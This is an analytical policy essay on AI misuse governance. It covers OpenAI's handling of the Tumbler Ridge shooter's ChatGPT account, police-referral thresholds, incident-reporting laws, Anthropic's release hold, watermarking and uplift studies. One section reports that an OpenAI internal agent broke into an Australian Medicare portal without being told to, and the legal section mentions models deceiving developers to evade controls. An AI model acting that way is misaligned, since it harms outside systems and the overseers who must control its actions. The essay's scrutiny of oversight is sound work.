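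OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the basic facts about the user's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. About a dozen employees had reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026).

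Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

The main dispute is about how OpenAI reached its decision in June 2025. On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled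 the investigators to protect the company's image.

One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't claim to know directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In his published statements, Kwon discusses who made the decision and why, but not whether any investigators had recommended a referral.

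The evidence that employees disagreed is stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff debated alerting the police before deciding against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's coverage. Some probably wanted to report the account. The public evidence does not show who made the final decision, or whether that person rejected a formal recommendation.

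Some claims about what the conversations contained are also allegations. OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs sealed, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, mainly of guidance on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation as one reason to seal them. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the government of British Columbia had asked for sealing, and that the province opposed it.

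*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) described the passages that became public on 8 December. According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about a mass casualty attack. In another exchange, she wrote that she was going to carry out a shooting at an Edmonton shopping centre, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously but was "not calling the cops".

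The date of the second exchange matters because, if she wrote it before the June ban, OpenAI's reviewers may have seen a specific target when they decided there was no credible and imminent planning. If she wrote it later, on the second account, those reviewers could not have known about it, and the failure would lie in OpenAI's monitoring of that account.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Families of seven other victims had already sued in April, alleging that OpenAI was negligent and aided and abetted the shooting. British Columbia sued on 21 September. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

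OpenAI first responded to the victims' lawsuits by arguing that a California court was the wrong place to hear them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported on 18 September that the company wanted the cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The province's decision to sue in California three days later somewhat weakened OpenAI's argument that British Columbia had the greater interest in hearing the cases.

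In a separate motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The court has not yet ruled on this argument. Bot Mutiny dates the motion to 7 December, but IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier and that a less redacted version became public that day.

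OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that ChatGPT didn't simply go along with her, but they don't show how often it gave her what she asked for. So many refusals are also a warning sign. If many of them came on the second account, OpenAI should explain why nobody there reviewed it.

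The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI replies that after several safe answers, she complained about the newer version and wrote that she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is some evidence that the safeguards frustrated her, but it is less reassuring about public safety, because another company would have had no reason to know that OpenAI had banned her.

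### How OpenAI changed its referral rule

In her February letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals "more flexible", because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She added that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today.

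OpenAI still describes its threshold in much the same words, but it has changed what evidence reviewers can accept. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), it promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Someone who read only the threshold could not tell the old rule, under which OpenAI did not contact the police, from the new one, under which it would have. A government that wants to hold a company to a referral promise therefore needs to see the detailed criteria, including worked cases.

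O'Leary's statement about the June account is also easy to make now that everyone knows what happened. OpenAI could test it by mixing the record from June 2025 with similar cases and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If most reviewers referred that account but not the harmless accounts, the new criteria would be an improvement.

It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts on them "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work came before the shooting. Global News asked for an exact date but did not get one. If the new criteria were already in force before the shooting, rechecking recently banned accounts might have led OpenAI to refer this one. A company that loosens its referral rule should recheck cases it decided not to refer under the old one, at least those from the past year or so.

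In the letter, O'Leary also committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, improving its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassessing the thresholds in its automated systems. According to The Logic, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, had told reporters there were "systemic issues" with OpenAI's protocols, including how it judged whether a threat was credible and imminent.

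### Comparing two thresholds

With a looser threshold, reviewers find more dangerous people but also report more harmless ones. Suppose that in one year they examine 1,000 users who talk about violence, 20 of whom will attempt a serious attack unless someone intervenes.

Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer a user only if the user has discussed a target, a means and a time. This identifies 30% of the dangerous users and wrongly refers 1% of the 980 others. Under a flexible threshold, reviewers can refer a user who hasn't discussed all three if the whole record is worrying enough. This identifies 75% of the dangerous users but wrongly refers 15% of the others.

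| Result (assumed figures) | Strict threshold | Flexible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True referrals | 6 | 15 |
| False referrals | 10 | 147 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 5 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 38% | 9% |

The flexible threshold finds nine more dangerous people but also leads to 137 more false referrals, or about 15 for each additional person found. Many people would accept that if the police began with a quiet check of their own records, but fewer would if armed officers went to every address.

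The trade-off gets much worse if attackers are rarer. With only two dangerous people among the 1,000, the flexible threshold would produce about 155 more false referrals for each additional attacker it found. Disagreements about the right threshold may really be about how many account holders are dangerous, which nobody knows with any confidence.

Expert review could improve on both thresholds. In the case with 20 dangerous people, behavioural experts might read the 162 referrals made under the flexible threshold and reject two-thirds of the false ones, along with one true one by mistake. That would leave 14 true referrals and 49 false ones, so about 22% would be correct. Compared with the strict threshold, the company would find eight more dangerous people and make 39 more false referrals, or about five for each additional dangerous person found. This is a good reason to pay for experts,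 though they may be less accurate than assumed here when they have only a transcript.

A company could not fill in such a table from its own records. When the police prevent an attack, the referral may look like a false alarm because nothing happened. The company may learn that it missed a case only after an attack, and only if someone connects the attacker with an account. Police could help by telling companies what they found after each referral, as far as privacy law allows.

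### Should companies have a duty to warn?

OpenAI promises to notify the police about imminent and credible threats, but it argues in court that the law doesn't require this. The two positions are consistent. If the court agrees that there is no duty, though, potential victims will have to rely on the promise.

The argument for a duty to report is that a company may know about a threat when nobody else does, and can easily pass it on. In June 2025 OpenAI's staff had already found and read the conversations, so reporting them would not have required new surveillance. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems are those who make money from them. He argues that companies should not be left to regulate themselves and that the law should require them to report violent threats.

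Even if OpenAI had reported the user, the police might have lacked grounds to act in June 2025, and the plaintiffs would still have to show that a report would have made a difference. But the police could have combined OpenAI's information with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

The comparison with psychotherapists is imperfect. A therapist has clinical training, meets the patient and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be joking, writing fiction or describing thoughts that frighten them. The company's outside experts have clinical knowledge, but they too judge a transcript without meeting the person. But some users tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a therapist, and the company has an exact record of what they wrote.

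A duty modelled on the therapist's, as OpenAI describes it, might not cover many mass shootings, because it depends on a threat against a readily identifiable person and someone who plans to attack a school may not name anyone. The plaintiffs therefore probably need the court to accept a broader duty, unless the logs show that Van Rootselaar identified her victims in advance. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

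Critics of a duty to report worry most about false reports and privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a response to the Tumbler Ridge case, law professor Geist (2026) warned that users could face "police investigations or worse" if the standard for reporting is too low. Geist also argued that the same rule would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

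A duty could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Many people who have violent thoughts will never act on them, and some may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop mentioning such thoughts, and then ChatGPT couldn't suggest professional help. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when OpenAI disclosed that it might report threats to the police. But anger online doesn't show how many people at risk stopped confiding.

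These objections are strong against a duty to search everyone's conversations and report anything suspicious, but weaker against a duty to report when trained staff have already read a conversation and concluded that someone faces serious danger. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, although a police report intrudes further. Because this narrower duty would depend on the reviewers' conclusion, the company would have to record it in writing before managers made the final decision. The duty might also tempt a company to look less closely at conversations, which would need a separate remedy.

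Geist would rather make companies publish their standards for escalating cases than broaden their duty to report. Governments would set uniform requirements if those standards were too strict. Geist would judge OpenAI on its processes and on whether it followed them. That is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake under a reasonable rule, but it does little to protect the public if the rule is bad.

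### What OpenAI publishes about its decisions

OpenAI stated in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or slightly more than two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company did not break the total down by country or type of threat. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the total what effect the more flexible criteria had.

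OpenAI has promised to report regularly on this work. 三言科技's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) reports that the first Community Safety Report will appear in early 2027 and cover violence prevention and how well the safeguards worked in the second half of 2026. OpenAI had already changed its criteria by February 2026, so the report will also need figures from 2025 to show the effect of that change.

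OpenAI's page on content moderation explains suspensions and appeals but gives no totals for either. Totals would be useful but easy to misread. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts, 500 users appeal and 100 succeed. The company could report that it reversed 1% of its suspensions, while a critic could say it was wrong in 20% of the cases it reconsidered. Neither figure is the true error rate, because some innocent users never appeal and some guilty ones do. To estimate that rate, the company would have to give a random sample of suspensions to new reviewers who didn't know the first decision.

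## Reporting incidents and correcting a released model

Suspending an account stops one person for a while, but that person may have found a trick that others can learn and use, such as presenting every scam message as material for staff training. To find out whether there is also a weakness to correct, the developer can repeat the request many times from a new account with no history. If the model often writes the scam message, the weakness is in the model or its filters.

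### What a developer does about a weakness

Suppose the forty accounts that impersonated a bank all used the staff-training trick. The developer first has to contain the problem. It can add a temporary filter for similar requests and stop the automatic deletion of relevant logs. Stopping the deletion is easy to forget, and under a 30-day retention rule each day of delay loses another day of evidence. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, available from the Future of Life Institute, warns that information about serious incidents is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of the incident.

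Next the developer checks how far the weakness extends. It searches its logs for other accounts that used the trick, and tests whether the trick works in other languages or on its other models. If a cloud company holds the logs, the developer has to ask that company to search them.

After choosing a correction, the developer tells its deployers and any authority entitled to a report. Deployers need to hear early because they know their customers' names and can check their own records. But a message to thousands of deployers will also reach a few dishonest ones, so describing the signs of misuse is safer than explaining how it was done.

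The last step is to publish an account of the weakness so that other developers can test their models for it. Publishing too soon helps criminals, and some details may never be safe to publish if open-weight models have the same flaw. Companies that sign the EU Code agree not to delay publication of outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, as long as the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure. That limit doesn't oblige a company to publish weaknesses that its own staff find.

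### Choosing a correction

The table compares four corrections for a hosted model. The times are rough estimates.

| Correction | Time to take effect | How easily the developer can undo it | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or stricter filter | Hours to days | Easily | The service refuses more harmless requests |
| Narrower access | Days | Fairly easily, though some customers may have left | Customers outside the approved group lose a feature or the whole model |
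| Replaced version | Hours if an older version is safe, weeks if the model needs retraining | Easily, while the old version still exists | Products keep running but may behave differently |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Technically easily, but customers may not return | Products built on the model stop working |

A filter is usually the best first response because it is quick to deploy and the developer can adjust it the next day. But it can also refuse harmless requests. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, a filter that wrongly refuses one more request in every thousand would turn away 10,000 a day. Attackers will also look for new wording, so a filter that matches the original trick too closely may not work for long.

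Retraining can remove more of the weakness than a filter can, but it can also introduce new faults, so the developer has to repeat its safety tests. It makes sense to add the filter immediately, retrain afterwards, and keep the filter until tests show the new version is safe without it.

Replacing a model version may disrupt deployers more than adding a filter. The small firm that sells the estate agents' assistant has tested its product with one version of the model. If the new version refuses to write anything about deposits, honest estate agents lose a feature they use every week. Advance notice would give the firm time to adapt, but it would also give fraudsters more time with the old version. The developer could compromise by keeping the old version available for a few weeks behind a strict filter.

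Restricting access is more useful when a capability is dangerous no matter how people ask for it. One of the EU Code's examples of safety measures is staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results come in. After an incident, a developer could limit the capability to vetted users again.

Withdrawal is justified when the possible harm is severe and the milder corrections have failed. Under the Code, companies promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) are no longer acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could recall an open-weight model only by asking people to delete their copies and asking cloud companies to stop offering it.

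### Who must report what

Developers have reporting duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and similar duties will soon apply in New York and Illinois. The EU Code is a voluntary way of complying with mandatory duties under the AI Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the same date for most of the Illinois law, which the state's governor signed in July 2026.

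| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A serious incident involving the model, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, a serious cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Confidential under the AI Act |
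| California (SB 53) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police if the risk is imminent | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York (RAISE Act), from 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The developer need not publish its report |
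| Illinois (SB 315), from 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general, or a body such as the police if the risk is imminent | The developer need not publish its report |

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

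- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists similar categories for Illinois.

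The reporting deadline also depends on when the time limit begins. In Illinois, it begins when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer therefore can't wait until it is certain before reporting, but it could still delay the investigation that would give it those facts.

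New York and Illinois will also have a channel for the public to report incidents, so a bank or a researcher could report one without waiting for the developer. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a report in New York must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to describe the correction. The EU Code is better on this point because companies that sign it also promise to report possible corrective measures (AI Office, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

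Publishing an incident report may show others how to repeat an attack, and a company that expects bad publicity may describe an incident less frankly. The AI Act's confidentiality rules and California's exemption from public records requests address both problems. California law also lets officials share reports with the governor, lawmakers and federal agencies after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year. But the public still can't tell whether a particular developer reported a particular incident, and customers may never learn that a product they use was involved.

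In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that companies be required to publicly disclose any serious incident attributed to a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that California must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents to the government. It also treats sorting incoming reports as an open problem. An agency that receives hundreds of vague reports may miss an important one.

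Incident reporting starts only after something has gone wrong, but companies that sign the EU Code also promise post-market monitoring, gathering evidence about a released model's abilities and effects to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. The Code's examples include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, and records of users who broke the rules. Companies must consider these examples but don't have to adopt each one. They must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one. These commitments are much more specific than the G7's request to look for "patterns of misuse", although they cover only systemic risks.

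### Misuse that no one has to report

Most everyday misuse falls below all of these triggers. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

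This second condition excludes much of what people ordinarily call misuse. If criminals closely directed a model through a hack that caused $2 billion in damage, the hack would pass the financial threshold, but a person would have been supervising it. It would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so it would be a critical safety incident only if it met one of the other three definitions. Illinois also excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

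The American threshold is high enough to exclude the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, where the dead and injured together numbered well under 50. A similar attack in the EU might be reportable, because one death can be enough, but only if the developer had reason to think its model had contributed. None of these incident triggers would have applied when OpenAI made its decision about the banned account in 2025, because no one had yet been hurt.

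Several common kinds of misuse would normally fall below every trigger in the table:

- **Small frauds.** If the forty accounts took €400 from each of 5,000 bank customers, the total would be €2 million. An EU regulator might call that serious harm to property if it added the losses together, but each loss alone would be too small.
- **Covert influence.** Inventing forty residents to oppose a reservoir causes no injury or obvious damage to property.
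- **Minor hacking.** A user who breaks into one shop's website with a model's help is unlikely to cause a serious breach.
- **Failed attempts and near misses.** A developer may discover that hundreds of people know how to get past its filters. If nobody has yet caused serious harm, it has no incident to report.

Near misses are the most important events that incident reporting leaves out, because they give a developer and a government time to act. Under the EU Code, a near miss may lead a company to reassess its own safety framework, but the duty to report to the AI Office covers only serious incidents.

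A voluntary commitment could cover these cases with little extra work for developers. A developer could promise to tell affected deployers about a weakness within two days of confirming it, and to report to the government each quarter how many weaknesses there were, how many accounts used each one, and how long they took to correct. Smaller developers could make the same promise, even though the state laws apply only to developers of the largest models.

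### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody is known to have told it to hack anything. The break-in was therefore the model's own act rather than misuse by a user, but it is a useful test of how quickly a developer reports harm to an outsider.

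Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after retrospectively reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

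The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's email therefore came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what had happened, then at least 29 more to send the email. It deserves some credit for finding the breach on its own in such a large review, and for offering to brief the agency and supply evidence. But the 29-day delay is hard to excuse, because the hole in the portal was still there when Services Australia checked in September, and anyone else who found it during those weeks could have used it.

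Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). The known damage was limited. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*), but three other government systems were potentially compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). A government can't check a developer's assurance that little harm was done until it knows which systems to examine.

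If a 72-hour limit had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, or by 27 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI missed both dates, but the breach would probably not have met either state's definition of a reportable incident, because it injured nobody and fell far short of the catastrophic threshold. The EU's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches is a closer match, but the server was in Australia, and it is unclear whether the breach was serious enough for the rule to apply.

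A strict deadline also wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days if OpenAI knew nothing until August. All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that reviews its records slowly can report an incident long after it happened without missing a deadline. A commitment to report quickly therefore also needs a deadline for reviewing agents' activity. It should name a contact at each government and require the developer to keep trying until someone confirms receipt.

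### Anthropic's hold on new releases

A developer can also respond to weak safeguards by holding back its next model. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause had delayed some launches.

This hold on releases, which has no fixed length, is easy to confuse with another decision in the same essay, to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage about misuse classifiers but describes the six weeks as a delay in release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that the delay applies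 to pretraining and that its main aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay.

The best argument for the hold is that harm is easier to prevent before release. Customers don't yet depend on the model, so Anthropic avoids the disruption of withdrawing it later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei presents such delays as costly choices that can pressure rivals to adopt similar practices.

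Critics have mostly discussed the essay as a whole and the training delay, not the hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought a much longer slowdown was necessary. He also supported giving the government power to block releases, since he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work accurately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but argued that it does not always do so and that its standards are still "woefully inadequate".

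It is hard to tell how much the hold costs Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delays would cost little, or welcomed a sign of caution, but they were reacting to the whole essay, not only the delays. A rival that releases a stronger model during the hold could still take some of Anthropic's customers.

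The hold does nothing about misuse of the Claude models already on sale. Anthropic presumably considers its filters adequate for those models, but a fraudster can keep using them or use another company's model. Because the hold covers only "general release", Anthropic could also still give a new model to selected customers, which may be reasonable if it vets them and monitors what they do.

In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei doesn't say how well the improved classifiers must perform. Anthropic could therefore end the hold after a small improvement and truthfully say it had kept its promise. It could make the promise firmer by publishing, before ending the hold, the share of a fixed set of attacks that the classifiers must stop and a limit on how many harmless requests they may refuse. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture already work inside the company with employee-like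 access and could run the test before the next general release.

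## Tracing a harm back to a model and a company

Attribution means showing that a harm came about through a particular model, account and company. A developer can correct a weakness without knowing whom it has hurt, but a victim has to start from the harm and trace it back. Suppose a house buyer pays a €30,000 deposit into a bank account named in an email that seems to come from her estate agent, and later suspects that the fraudster wrote the email with AI. She would need to find out whether the fraudster used AI, which model and user account produced the email, whether the model made a difference, and who is legally responsible, and failing to answer any one of these questions could leave her without a claim.

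### Did the fraudster use AI?

The email itself proves little. Some software is designed to recognise AI writing by its style, such as very predictable word choices, but formal letters by people often have the same features. A high score from this software might justify further enquiries, but it would be weak evidence against anyone.

A provenance label is better evidence. It is a record attached to a file that names the service that made the content. Its digital signature is hard to forge, so a valid label is good evidence that AI made a picture. But a screenshot does not preserve the label, and the plain text of an email cannot contain one, so a missing label proves almost nothing about whether AI made the content.

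A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. In an image, it consists of small pixel changes that a detector can find but people can't see. In one common method for text, the model uses a secret key to split its vocabulary in half before choosing each word, and it picks more often from one half. Nobody would notice this in a sentence, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words in a longer passage.

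The figures in the next table are illustrative. Suppose that about 50% of the words in ordinary text are favoured by chance, and 70% in watermarked text. The detector reports a watermark if it finds at least 128 favoured words in a 200-word text, or at least 19 in a 20-word text. At either length, it would wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary texts.

| Watermarked text | Favoured words on average | Chance of detection |
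|---|---|---|
| 200 words, copied unchanged | 140 | About 97% |
| 200 words, half of them rewritten | 120 | About 13% |
| 20 words, copied unchanged | 14 | Less than 1% |

So the detector would recognise a long email that the fraudster copied unchanged, but would miss nearly every text message. Rewriting may weaken the watermark more than the table shows, because many schemes divide the vocabulary according to the previous word, so changing one word also disrupts the watermark in the next.

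A careful fraudster can avoid a text watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the step that adds it, and a user of a hosted model can ask a second model to rephrase the text. In Action 7 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 governments ask for "reliable" authentication where technically feasible, and for tools that let people check whether content came from a developer's system. They don't set a maximum error rate, so a developer whose tool missed most edited text could still say it had followed the code.

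### Which model, and whose account?

Under Action 7, provenance data "need not include user information", so it can identify the model without identifying the user. Leaving that information out is reasonable because a mark that named the user would expose dissidents and whistleblowers as well as fraudsters. But the house buyer then needs the developer's logs to find out who used the model.

The developer can search its stored answers for the email. It would split the text into short overlapping runs of words and look for answers that share many of them, so that a few edits would not hide the match. But if the search wrongly matched even one stored answer in a million, searching 300 million answers would return about 300 false matches. Business emails are full of stock phrases, so the real error rate could be much higher.

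Even a perfect match can point to the wrong person, because a recipient might have pasted the email into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam. The developer has to check whether the model wrote the text or the user supplied it, and whether the conversation took place before the fraudster sent the email.

| Case | Provenance label | Watermark | Search of stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short plain text | Has nowhere to go | Has too few words to show up | Works only if the wording is unusual |
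| Edited content | Often lost in copying | Weakens with each change | Works if long passages survive |
| Open-weight model | User can leave it out | User can switch it off | The developer has no logs of private use |
| Several models together | May name only the last service | May come only from the last model | Each company finds only its own part |

The search also has to happen before the developer deletes the answers, which it often does after 30 days. The developer could keep scrambled fingerprints of the answers for longer. This would expose less private text than keeping the answers would, but anyone who obtained the fingerprints could still test whether the model had written a particular sentence.

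People who use several models are harder to trace, and using several may be common. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to models from several developers and let them combine the answers freely. If an attacker worked this way, no single company's logs would contain the whole plan, and each part might look harmless.

At the other extreme, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on far better records than an investigator could expect. It studied penetration testers, who attack a computer network with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The 20 testers who worked with an AI agent all used the same model, and the researchers had more than 106,000 log entries and recordings of every screen. From these records, they identified 1,131 moments when a person stepped in to steer, check or stop the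 agent.

They also found that testers who used the same model setup tended to follow similar routes through the network. Such a route might give an investigator without logs a weak hint about which model an intruder used, but other models may tend to take the same route.

Even the right account may be in a false name or belong to a deployer with thousands of customers.

### Did the model make a difference?

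A model made no difference to a house buyer's loss if the fraudster would have written an equally convincing email without it. The difference a model makes is called its uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines uplift "relative to public tools alone". This comparison is essential because a model may give an alarming answer that anyone could have found with a search engine.

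The best way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

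Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on several individual tasks and usually got further through the steps, so the models may have helped somewhat. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

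Results on a computer were quite different. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert results. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort, but this seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

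The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on these two studies, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible, since a model can't do the physical work itself. But the studies also differed in whether they measured the accuracy of answers or the completion of a long procedure. Both used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones might help more in the laboratory too.

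Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, in which 527 non-experts planned attacks on paper. One group had only a search engine, and another had a pre-release model from the start. A third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon, where several of them worked, changed the model's training and filters, and later tests no longer found that uplift.

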